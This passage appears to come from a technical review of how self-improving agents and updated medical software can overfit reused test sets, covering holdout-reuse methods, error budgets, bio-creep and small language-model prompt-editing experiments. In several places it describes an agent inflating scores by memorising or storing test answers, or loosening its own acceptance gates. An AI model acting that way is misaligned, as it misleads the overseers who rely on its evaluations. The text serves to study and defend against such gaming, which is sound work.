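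Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new data.

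### The tree of possible candidates

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, consider a developer who learns only whether each change was approved. The first candidate is fixed. There are two possible second candidates, one to follow an approval and one to follow a rejection, and four possible third candidates. Over T tests, the number of possible candidates is

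1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1.

The developer's strategy determines this whole tree before anyone looks at the test data, although the developer will follow only one path through it. A union bound over the tree therefore covers whichever candidates the developer ends up testing.

The table compares reusing the same test set with using fresh data for every test. Both calculations use the earlier Hoeffding formula, with a 5% error budget split equally among the tests and a 90% chance of detecting a gain of one percentage point.

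| | Fresh tasks for each test | One test set for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses covered, 20 tests | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Test level, 20 tests | 0.0025 | 0.000000048 |
| Tasks per test, 20 tests | 314,000 | 632,000 |
| Tasks per test, 1,000 tests | 435,000 | 15.6 million |
| Different tasks in total, 1,000 tests | 435 million | 15.6 million |

For 20 tests, the level for the tree is about 52,000 times lower, but the agent needs only about twice as many tasks per test. The difference in tasks per test grows in longer chains, because the logarithm of 2^T grows in proportion to T. Even so, for 1,000 tests the agent has to collect far fewer different tasks for the reused set than for all the fresh sets combined. It needs more computing time, though, because it has to run every candidate on all 15.6 million tasks in the reused set.

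The tree also gets much larger if the agent sees more than a verdict. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so the logarithm of the tree's size grows about ten times as fast. An agent that sees which tasks it failed learns even more, and this kind of counting soon becomes useless.

A chain with few acceptances has a much smaller tree of possible candidates. Dwork and colleagues use this fact in SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout data and stops after a set number of yes answers. If an agent runs up to 1,000 tests but stops after ten acceptances, the tree has about 2.7 × 10²³ candidates instead of about 10³⁰¹. The test set then needs about 1.6 million tasks, roughly a tenth as many as for the full tree. After the tenth acceptance, the agent needs a new test set.

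### Releasing less information

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the best score so far by a fixed step, and rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. With a step of one percentage point, the best score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions a participant makes. A list of when the score rose and by how much contains everything the participant has learned. By Blum and Hardt's count, this list takes about 2,900 bits after a million submissions, compared with a million bits for unrestricted yes-or-no answers.

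The worst-case error in the best score then grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n, apart from constants. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly the square root of log(k)/n. When they simulated their attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected by chance. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real photo-rating competition. The Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard, which had little overfitting to begin with.

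By the count above, the guarantee still requires about ten million test cases to keep the best score within two percentage points of the truth after a million submissions, with 95% confidence. The guarantee also covers only the accuracy of the best score. To ensure that every rise is a real improvement, the step would have to be about four times the sampling error.

Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A self-improving agent would likewise need data in proportion to the number of branches if it explored them in parallel, with a separate Ladder for each, and shared what it learned among them.

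Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout method, relies on noise. An agent could score each candidate on development tasks that it may study freely, while a separate program scores the candidate on hidden tasks. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points plus or minus some noise, the program returns the development score, so the agent learns only that the scores roughly agree. Otherwise, the program returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the program stops returning scores.

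The noise masks the influence of any single hidden task, so the agent can't easily tune its candidates to those tasks. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden tasks, as long as few candidates overfit. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although its reported accuracy could be off by up to four percentage points. An error that large would hide most of the gains a self-improving agent is likely to find.

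Dwork and colleagues ran the experiment with looser settings than their proof requires. To answer 10,000 questions within one percentage point, with 95% confidence and an allowance of 100, their theorem would require about 21 billion hidden tasks.

### Passing on the allowance after an approval

Feng and colleagues wanted a method for medical software, where a test set may contain only a few hundred patients. They keep the one-bit feedback but replace the equal division of the error budget with a graph. Each possible candidate starts with a share of the budget, and when a candidate is approved, its share moves to the tests that come next.

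This doesn't raise the familywise error rate. If the approval was correct, that test didn't use up any of the allowed risk. If it was wrong, the chain already contains a false acceptance, so later mistakes don't affect the rate. A developer who expects every change to pass could assign all of the allowed risk to the first test and carry it forward after each approval, but the first rejection would leave none for later tests.

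Two of the procedures also use correlation between candidates. Successive versions of a model often make many of the same errors, so their test scores tend to be too high or too low together, and the union bound overstates the combined risk. One procedure adjusts for correlation among the candidates in a run of rejections. The other requires the developer to write down an update plan in advance, such as retraining at set times on all the data so far. The closer the real candidates stay to the planned ones, the less correction their tests need.

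Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tries to exploit the test set. The initial model was already the best possible, so every change was a mistake. The developer made 50 attempts on a test set of 100 cases, changing the weights of irrelevant variables and going further in any direction that was approved. When each test ran at an uncorrected level of 10%, the developer got at least one bad change approved in 75% of runs. On average, the final tests indicated that the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well a model ranks cases, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025. All the corrected procedures kept the error rate within 10%.

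Measured performance rose while true performance fell, which is a clearer sign of overfitting than the 75% figure. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of reuse, since fifty independent tests, each with a false acceptance rate of exactly 10%, would produce at least one false acceptance 99.5% of the time.

In another simulation, the developer kept retraining a model on new data, which usually improved it. The developer could test up to 15 changes on the same 800 cases, with a total error limit of 10%.

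| Procedure | Average number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Equal shares over the whole tree | 2 |
| Passing on shares after approvals | 4.5 |
| Also adjusting for correlation within runs of rejections | 5 |
| Also adjusting for correlation with a written plan | 5.5 |

Most of the gain came from passing on the shares. The final model's AUC averaged 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with equal shares. The procedures ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, where the model had to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead and the test set had 500 admissions. The differences were smaller there because the model made most of its progress early.

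These tests checked whether each candidate beat the original model by a margin that rose by 0.01 after every approval. Because they didn't compare the candidate with the version it would replace, it could pass while being worse than that version.

The simulated chains were also short. In the simulations, 80% of an approved candidate's share went to the next test, 80% of the rest to the test after one rejection, and so on. After ten rejections in a row, the next test would get less than a ten-millionth of the original share. A self-improving agent that rejects most of its proposals would need the shares to shrink much more slowly.

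### Fresh draws from a frozen pool

Wu and colleagues avoid the tree by testing a narrower claim. They fix a pool of tasks and, once the candidate is final, draw a new random sample from the pool with replacement. The candidate and the incumbent each have a fixed score on every task in the pool, whether or not the agent has seen it. Each new draw is therefore an unbiased observation of the difference between their average scores on the pool, whatever the agent has learned from earlier samples. Conditional validity holds again, and the simple sum of the test levels limits the risk over the whole chain.

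They applied this to an image classifier with a pool of 49,968 images and made 25,000 draws from the pool for each candidate. In the first test, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate had done 0.4 percentage points better on development data, but the counts were 401 for the candidate and 405 for the incumbent, so the system rejected it.

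The guarantee covers only performance on the pool. An agent that stored the answer to every pool image would correctly pass the test, because its accuracy on the pool would be higher, but it might be no better on new images. Scoring both versions on all 49,968 images would have given the exact difference on the pool without a statistical test. Redrawing saves computing time but doesn't address whether a long chain of changes has become specialised to the pool.

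The improvement adopted in this run carried over to 12,804 separate images, where accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. But a chain with one acceptance gives little information about reusing the same test set for thousands of rounds.

### When every version belongs to a limited class

Instead of limiting what the agent learns, a designer can limit what it can become. Suppose an agent can change only ten on-off settings. It then has 1,024 possible versions. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the chance that the measured success rate of any of N versions is off by more than ε on n tasks is at most

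2N × e^(−2nε²).

With N = 1,024, about 53,000 tasks are enough to measure every version to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The agent can then run any number of tests on those tasks, in any order, because the bound already covers every version it could propose. If the agent could instead write any 100-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would need about 5.4 million tasks, again however long the chain is.

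Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) extend this argument to infinite classes in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They measure a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. If the dimension is at most K, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measurement errors of all members are simultaneously at most ε, which is proportional to √((K + log(1/δ))/n).

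Their acceptance rule has two gates. The candidate must belong to a class that the designer fixed before seeing the test data, and its measured error rate must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the incumbent's, where τ is the improvement the designer wants to guarantee. At worst, the test understates the candidate's error by ε and overstates the incumbent's by ε, so the true error rate falls by at least τ.

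The agent takes the risk δ only once, much as an agent that relies on proofs takes the risk of false axioms only once. But it can't accept small improvements. If ε is one percentage point, for example, the measured gain has to be at least two points even when τ is zero. A positive τ also limits the number of acceptances, as does a maximum score.

The argument fails when self-modification enlarges the class. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent sorts points on a line into two groups using a polynomial whose degree it can raise. A polynomial of degree d can label any d + 1 distinct points in every possible way. An agent that reaches degree 99 can therefore fit any set of labels on 100 distinct test points, including random ones. Each increase in degree may look like an improvement when the agent is only fitting the test set more closely.

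The limit on complexity must cover all the versions an agent can reach, not just each version separately. An agent that holds one fixed program at a time has the simplest possible class at each step, but over a long chain it may be able to reach a program for every possible set of test answers. Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee for every possible distribution of tasks exists exactly when the combined class of all reachable versions has a finite VC dimension. A coding agent that can add tools, memory and new programs without limit has no such guarantee. The agent must also be unable to loosen the limit or rewrite the gates.

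Performance won't necessarily fall when the guarantee is lost. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better on new data than worst-case bounds imply. Whether repeated testing causes serious overfitting in practice is an empirical question.

### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

The first large tests of this question were in image recognition. For years, researchers tuned their models to the public test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describe new test sets built by following the original procedures as closely as possible.

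Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each percentage point gained on the old test sets corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. If repeated testing had caused the drop, newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. The 2018 study concluded that tuning on the test set had not led to overfitting, and attributed the lower accuracy to small natural differences between the old and new images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reviews these studies and a similar one on handwritten digits. It concludes that the best way to do well on the new test set would seemingly have been to keep making small gains on the old one.

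One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that a researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, and so learns little about the individual test cases. Correlation between models also helps, because similar models have fewer independent chances to score well by luck.

Recent language models can overfit in another way, because their training data may include the test questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes this contamination from excessive training on the kinds of tasks in a benchmark, which can also inflate scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% as contaminated. When the researchers reworded 100 questions to refer to things indirectly,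 the accuracy of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Some of that drop may be because the indirect wording is harder to understand.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and newer models. Some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. This correction may be too harsh, since a model might have solved some of the questions without having seen them. Still, the change in ranking contrasts with the image studies, where the ranking hardly changed.

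The image studies are reassuring for a self-improving agent only if the agent learns as little from each test as those researchers did. An agent that can read the test tasks, or save its past attempts at them in memory, can write the answers into its next version. Small test sets add to the danger because chance affects their scores more. If two equally good versions differ on 10% of tasks, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 tasks and by about 4.6 points on 48, the number of validation tasks for Cai and colleagues' programming agent.

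## Simulated chains in which the true effect of each change is known

In a simulation, the programmer sets the true effect of every candidate or can calculate it exactly, so every wrong decision can be identified, which isn't possible from a working agent's log. Simulations can also separate two reasons an agent might get worse over a long chain. The tests may give wrong results, or the acceptance rule may permit small losses that add up even when every result is correct.

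### Permitted losses that add up

A candidate that is exactly as accurate as the incumbent but costs half as much to run will usually fail a test for higher accuracy. To let such changes through, a designer can set a non-inferiority margin e, the largest loss the test tolerates. If each accepted candidate is worse than its predecessor by almost e, the loss after K acceptances is almost

K × e.

With a margin of one percentage point, an agent that starts at a 90% success rate could drop to about 60% after thirty acceptances, even though all thirty were correct by the rule's standard.

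Statisticians call this bio-creep and first worried about it in drug trials. Once an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers test a new drug against the existing one and require only that it not be much worse. The new drug may then become the standard for the next trial. Later simulation studies cite D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), *Non-inferiority trials*, and Fleming (2007), *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, for the idea.

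In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of drug trials to estimate how often bio-creep would occur. Each series began with a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that cut the rate of deaths or other events by a third. Ten more trials followed, each of which had to show that a new drug kept at least half of the current standard's effect. An approved drug became the new standard if its estimated effect was larger than the current standard's. In the worst case, each new drug would replace the last and keep only half its effect, leaving the tenth with less than 0.1% of the original effect. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions.

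Bio-creep was rare as long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial. In the least favorable combination, with small trials and new drugs that were on average much weaker than the original, an ineffective drug was approved in 6.0% of series, and in many combinations this never happened. The standard's true effect tended to move up and down instead of steadily falling, presumably because a drug had to look better than the standard to replace it.

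The results were worse when the drugs gradually stopped working. In one version, the share of patients who could respond to any of the drugs fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3% of series, and waiting for five times as many events in each trial lowered that maximum only to 10.2%. When the analysis also treated the standard's estimated effect as exact, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 48% of series and a harmful one in up to 36%.

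Everson-Stewart and Emerson looked more closely at one combination with falling effects. In the series that went wrong, the first trial had on average given a higher estimate of the original drug's effect than it had in the other series. An agent could make the same mistake if it never reran its old versions and just added up the gains it had estimated. If an early estimate was too high by chance, every later version would look better than it was.

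Poor measurement is also more dangerous when a test allows a margin, because anything that blurs the difference between two versions makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, whereas it makes a test for improvement harder to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Suppose an agent's candidate version is six points worse than the incumbent, but a faulty scoring program gives both versions the same mark on a fifth of the tasks. The measured loss is then 4.8 points, and with enough data the candidate will pass a test with a five-point margin.

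An agent could divide a total margin among its acceptances, as it divides an error budget, but this takes far more data. Showing that an equally good candidate is within some margin takes about as much data as detecting a gain of that size, so the data needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. It grows only logarithmically as the test level shrinks. In the earlier example, where two versions differ on 10% of tasks, limiting the total loss to five points over 100 acceptances would require a margin of 0.05 points and about 3.4 million tasks for each test.

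Comparing each candidate with the original version, using a margin of five points, takes about 340 tasks, or about 1,000 if the two versions differ on 30% of tasks. *A victim of its own progress*, a review of migraine-prevention trials, similarly recommends tying the margin for drugs at least partly to the original placebo-controlled data. But an agent that compares candidates only with its original version could lose everything it has gained since.

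### Six policies for updating medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update diagnostic software under a protocol agreed in advance, without a new review for each change. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated six policies such a protocol might use for software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. The software's sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it is at most 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

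The simplest two policies are to approve every update and to approve none. Two others test each candidate at the 0.05 level, one against the latest approved version and the other against the original. The last two compare each candidate with all the versions approved so far and limit errors over a moving window of time. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final version over 50 simulated chains.

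| Policy | Proposals slowly worsen | Proposals worsen and improve in turn | Retraining on more data | Large gains each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 0.711 | 0.958 | 0.803 |
| Test against the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 | 0.802 |
| Test against the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 | 0.803 |
| Test against all approved versions, windowed budget | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 | 0.801 |
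| The same, with benchmark rewards | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.802 |
| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |

In the first column, each proposal loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other compared with the version in use, and the next proposal swaps the two measures. Each step is acceptable on its own, but two opposite steps together lower both measures by 0.0125. Testing only against the latest version let through about nine updates in 200 time points, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. This total loss of 0.073 exceeds the 0.05 margin, although no single step lowered sensitivity by more than 0.025.

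Comparing each new version with all previously approved versions kept sensitivity at 0.778. If the test results are correct, each new version is within 0.05 of every earlier one on both measures, so the loss from the best level reached can't exceed 0.05, however long the chain is.

The error budget played little part in this result. The policy that tested only against the original had no budget and did just as well, at 0.779. It did poorly in the second column, where proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. An update that undid most of the early progress still compared well with the original, so this policy kept approving bad updates. It approved an average of 42 updates, compared with about two under the windowed budget. Testing against the latest version worked well in this second case. Only the policies that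 took every approved version into account avoided a large loss in both cases.

### A budget that comes back

The more versions a candidate has to beat, the more tests it needs. Feng and colleagues limit the added risk by running the comparisons in order, from oldest version to newest, and stopping at the first failure. An unacceptable candidate is accepted only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. The risk for the whole set is therefore no larger than the significance level of a single test, so the policy can run each comparison at the full level.

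The expected number of bad approvals across successive candidates must stay at or below 0.2 within a window of 15 time points. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. Each test uses part of this allowance when it starts, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. If there were one candidate per time point and the allowance were split equally, each test would have a significance level of about 0.013. This is a form of alpha-investing in which the agent gains allowance by waiting.

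Because the allowance comes back, the policy avoids alpha-death, but it doesn't limit the risk over the whole chain. An expected 0.2 bad approvals per window could add up to between two and three over 200 time points and to about 130 over 10,000. Feng and colleagues note that an infinite window would give the strongest control but leave the policy with little power to approve later updates. They conclude that automatic approval can't provide both indefinite error control and fast progress. They suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and that the automatic policy handle updates in between.

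Under the other windowed policy, an approved version becomes a benchmark if a separate test with no margin shows that it is better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to one plus the expected number of benchmarks in the window, so each new benchmark allows more tests.

Rewarding approvals instead of benchmarks would let a manufacturer collect rewards without improving its product. Suppose one version has a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.80, and another has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.82. Each is an acceptable update to the other, so the manufacturer could switch back and forth and collect a reward every time. Neither is better than the other on both measures, so neither could become a benchmark after the other.

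### The price when updates are good

The final figures leave out most of the sensitivity lost under a strict policy, because the policy can catch up by the end. In the retraining simulation, the developer refitted the same model as patient data accumulated over 40 time points. Final sensitivity was only 0.006 higher when the policy approved everything than under the windowed budget. Averaged over the whole period, however, sensitivity was 0.922 when the policy approved everything, 0.840 when it tested against the latest version and 0.825 under the windowed budget. Most of the loss came from testing at all, which lowered average sensitivity by 0.082, while the stricter windowed budget lowered it by a further 0.015.

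Benchmark rewards did not change average sensitivity here because the model improved too slowly to earn many. They helped slightly when each proposal was four percentage points better than the version in use, raising average sensitivity over 20 time points from 0.753 to 0.757. In that case, testing against the latest version gave 0.771 and approving everything gave 0.790.

The preprint is inconsistent about the final performance gap between the policy with rewards and the one that tests against the latest version. The gap averages 4% in the text, but the table lists 0.802 for both policies. The journal version, published under the same title by Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), repeats the 4% in its text. The table fits the other results better. The windowed policies approved an average of three updates, and three improvements of four points would raise performance from the original 0.68 to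 0.80. Approving everything also ended at 0.803, so performance seems to have had a ceiling near 0.80. Without such a ceiling, the slower policy would keep falling further behind.

Fifty chains are enough to show a drop of seven points, but they give little information about rare errors. In several of the simulations the windowed policies made no bad approvals, but the true share of chains containing one could still be up to about 6%.

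### When the population changes

Both windowed policies assume that the patients stay the same. To test this assumption, Feng and colleagues made the performance of every version rise and fall in waves over 100 time points, with each proposal worse on average than the version in use. When all versions rose and fell together, their ranking never changed, so the windowed budget still worked. It made at most 0.02 bad approvals in any window, and the final sensitivity was the same as if the original had been kept.

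The policy failed when the waves were out of step. A proposal that was worse on average could then look better for a while, and the policy adopted it just before the advantage disappeared. Final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the original. Part of this gap comes from where the waves stood when the simulation stopped. The policy's average loss over the whole chain was about 2.5 points, with fewer than one update per chain.

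*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method that runs a family of approval rules instead of choosing one in advance. The rules differ in how readily they approve new versions and how strongly they assume that past performance will continue, and the method gives more weight to those that have done well. The software may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the population changes by no more than a known amount at each step, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin. In simulations, the method learned to decline more often when performance kept dropping and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable. The guarantee covers only average loss, so it does not limit the number of bad updates.

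### Screening alone in a task with exact answers

Wu and colleagues ran simulations closer to the accept-or-reject loop of a self-improving agent. In one, the agent calculates the areas under 36 curves, some of which oscillate much faster than others. It uses Simpson's rule, which divides a curve into intervals and fits a parabola to each pair of neighbouring ones. The agent can set the number of intervals to one of seven values. A setting's true performance is the share of the curves for which its answer is within a given tolerance of the exact area. The exact areas are known, so the true effect of every change is known too.

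Each proposal moves one or two settings up or down at random. An agent that adopts a candidate whenever it does better on a small screening sample makes frequent mistakes. With a tolerance of 0.001, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that lowered true performance. (A run counts even if the agent later moved back to a better setting.)

Wu and colleagues then added a confirmation test on fresh tasks, using either the same significance level every time or a global budget for the whole chain. Neither version produced a false acceptance in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. Confirmation took about 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone. The results are strong evidence for retesting promising candidates on fresh data, but they are no reason to prefer a global budget, because a constant level worked equally well.

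### What a global budget bought

A second simulation does show a difference between the two rules. It runs for 40 rounds and draws each candidate's true effect at random. A candidate with effect g wins a proportion (1 + g)/2 of its comparisons with the incumbent, so a gain of 0.10 means winning 55% of them. In the basic version, 25% of candidates bring a strong gain (0.25 in some runs and 0.10 in others), 20% bring a gain of 0.05, 30% change nothing and 25% bring a loss of 0.10.

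A candidate must win at least three of four screening comparisons before its confirmation test, which is the betting test described earlier with a stake of one fifth. The test checks the gambler's wealth after 32, 128 and 512 comparisons, and stops if the candidate has not passed by the last check. One rule sets the level of every confirmation test at 0.05, and the other sets the level of the k-th test at 0.05/[k(k+1)]. Each row of the table summarises 2,000 runs.

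| Strong gain | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Runs with a harmful acceptance | Real improvements accepted per run | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 for every test | 3.95% | 0.05% | 5.4 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Global budget | 0.15% | 0% | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 for every test | 3.95% | 0.05% | 1.3 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | Global budget | 0.15% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.031 |

In a variant where good changes make further good proposals more likely, the global budget cut the familywise error rate from 3.35% to 0.20% with strong gains of 0.25, and from 3.90% to 0.15% with gains of 0.10. All four comparisons start from the same random seed, so their close agreement isn't independent confirmation.

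Nearly all the errors that the budget prevented were harmless. In 78 of the 79 first-row runs with a false acceptance, the falsely accepted changes had no effect. The remaining run adopted one harmful change. Averaged over all 2,000 runs, that change lowered performance by 0.00005, while the global budget lowered it by 0.049 by rejecting real improvements. On these figures, the budget lost roughly a thousand times as much performance as it saved. The ratio rests on one harmful acceptance and leaves out any burden from useless changes, but correcting for either would have to change it about a thousandfold before the budget improved average performance.

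The global budget lowered final performance by about 4% when strong gains were 0.25, but by about 74% when they were only 0.10. With gains of 0.25, it also took 20% more data, because a stricter test needs more comparisons before it can stop.

Two features of the simulation make the constant level look safer than it would be in a long chain. Only about four useless candidates per run get past the screening, and each has about a 1% chance of passing the confirmation test. That chance is well below the permitted 5% because the test checks the wealth only three times and stops at 512 comparisons. Together these produce the familywise error rate of nearly 4%. In a chain of 1,000 rounds, about 94 useless candidates would reach confirmation and the familywise error rate would be around 60%, whereas the global budget would still keep it below 5%.

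The other is the choice of harmful candidates, which all lose 0.10 and are therefore easy to catch. Of those that passed the screening, fewer than one in 1,000 would pass confirmation. A candidate that lost 0.01 would pass about three-quarters as often as a useless one. If an agent mostly proposed such slightly damaging changes, most of its false acceptances would be harmful, though each would do little harm.

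### Where the missing improvements went

Wu and colleagues also calculated how often the confirmation test accepts a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons. They did this for the test used in the simulation and for one that spreads the gambler's money over six stakes, from 1/64 to 1/2. The last column gives the highest power that any test of the same level could reach with 512 comparisons.

| Level of the test | Stake of one fifth | Six stakes | Best possible test |
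|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28.7% | 25.6% | 73.3% |
| 1st test of the global budget | 23.6% | 17.5% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 15.1% | 8.2% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 4.6% | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 1.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |

Much of the loss comes from the size of the stake rather than the global budget. At a constant level of 0.05, the simulated test finds fewer than three in ten of these candidates, while the best possible test would find more than seven in ten. A 55% win rate is just below the break-even point for a stake of one fifth, so a candidate passes only if it has a lucky run early on. The six-stake test includes smaller stakes, but with a limit of 512 comparisons it did worse at every level.

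Screening removes more good candidates before the test begins. A candidate with a 55% win rate has a 39% chance of winning at least three of four comparisons. Its overall chance of acceptance is therefore 11% at the constant level and 1.8% at the tenth test of the global budget.

A better test can't solve the problem alone, because even the best possible one finds only 14.6% of these candidates at the tenth test. To find 90% of them, the agent would need more comparisons, about 2,100 at the tenth test and 2,800 at the fortieth.

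### From simulations to trained models

The revised paper includes one run in which the gate replaced a trained model, the image classifier from the earlier discussion of reused test pools. Wu and colleagues planned the run's two attempts in advance. The first test measured a gain of 11.9 percentage points, close to the 12.0 points measured on separate images.

The second candidate scored higher on development data, so an agent that kept every such change would have adopted it, but the confirmation test makes a gain of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Two tests are far too few to estimate an error rate, and Wu and colleagues don't claim to have measured one for long chains of training.

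The October 2025 version of the paper reported certified improvements in image classification and in a simulated lunar-landing task, among others, but the 2026 revision no longer counts several of these as certified. For example, training with smaller batches raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.5% to 87.9% over 25 pairs of training runs. The 2025 version put the lower limit for this gain just above zero, while the revision puts it at −80 percentage points.

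The improvement was very probably real, since accuracy varied by less than one point between runs and the gap was more than two. But the formula doesn't use what a researcher knows about likely accuracies. It allows for any difference from −100 to 100 points, and with a range that wide and only 25 pairs, it subtracts about 80 points as a precaution. In the landing task, the candidate did better in all 19 pairs of runs, by at least 165 points, but the lower limits in the revision are still below zero.

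Similar arithmetic undermines the main result of the 2025 version, a gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 over 30 pairs with a certified minimum of 0.3. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the full range of possible differences, gives a lower limit of about −34 points even if that one test uses the entire error budget of 10%. The revision also re-examines an older training run with 40 rounds of proposed changes. Under several assumptions about the test, the average plotted for round 21 gives lower limits between −0.34 and −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1. The revision treats the run only as exploratory evidence, because showing that changes were accepted on the basis of certificates would require the original paired results, the declared test and a record of which version came next.

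Certifying a training method this way takes a lot of computation because each observation requires a pair of complete training runs. For the CIFAR-10 gain, Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 8,000 pairs, even at an error level of 10%. Testing a finished model requires only its answers to individual images, so the later run could use 25,000 observations per candidate. However, the result applies only to that model.

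## Experiments with language-model agents that edit themselves

Experimenters don't set the true effect of a change to a real agent in advance, so they estimate it by testing accepted changes on tasks that the acceptance rule never used.

### Keeping every change that raises the score

ZayxShawn ran the accept-or-reject loop on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024, using versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The agent solved school mathematics problems and could change only its system prompt, the instructions that come before every problem. A separate language model proposed one edit per round. Every round used the same 40 development problems, and ZayxShawn then audited the edits on 120 others.

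In one set of runs, the agent's answers varied at random, as they do in most deployed agents, and no large improvement was available. The table gives averages over three runs for each size.

| Model size | Changes accepted when any higher score is enough | Share the audit labelled false | Change in accuracy | Changes accepted by the betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
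| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Two other statistical rules, a paired test of fixed size and a rule that controls the false discovery rate, also accepted fewer than one change per run. On a second set of arithmetic problems and on science questions, the lenient rule accepted 12 to 16 changes per run, and the audit labelled 67–93% of them false.

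The largest model adopted about 13 edits, all labelled false, and ended up no worse. Only the smallest model clearly seemed to get worse, and the evidence for that is weak. Its drop of 4.9 points just misses statistical significance, given three runs with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

The audit can also count a useless edit as a real improvement. If a useless edit changes the outcome on 12 of the 120 problems, it will score higher on the audit 39% of the time. The shares in the table are therefore rough, but the difference between 13 or more acceptances and fewer than one is far too large for audit errors to explain.

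### An improvement hidden among useless edits

A rule that accepts almost no modifications will always look good when no real improvements are available. ZayxShawn therefore also planted an improvement by starting the agent with a harmful instruction that the proposer could remove. Removing it raised accuracy by about 57 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 74 for the 3-billion-parameter model, with five runs for each.

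The betting test accepted exactly one change in every run, and the audit labelled none of them false. The lenient rule accepted an average of three or more changes per run, of which 42% were false for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the smaller model, both rules gained 57 points. For the larger one, the lenient rule averaged 54 points, with a standard deviation of 30, because harmful edits ruined some runs. The paired test of fixed size did as well as the betting test, but only the betting test could stop early. At 1.5 billion parameters, the betting test needed 18% fewer evaluations than the lenient rule.

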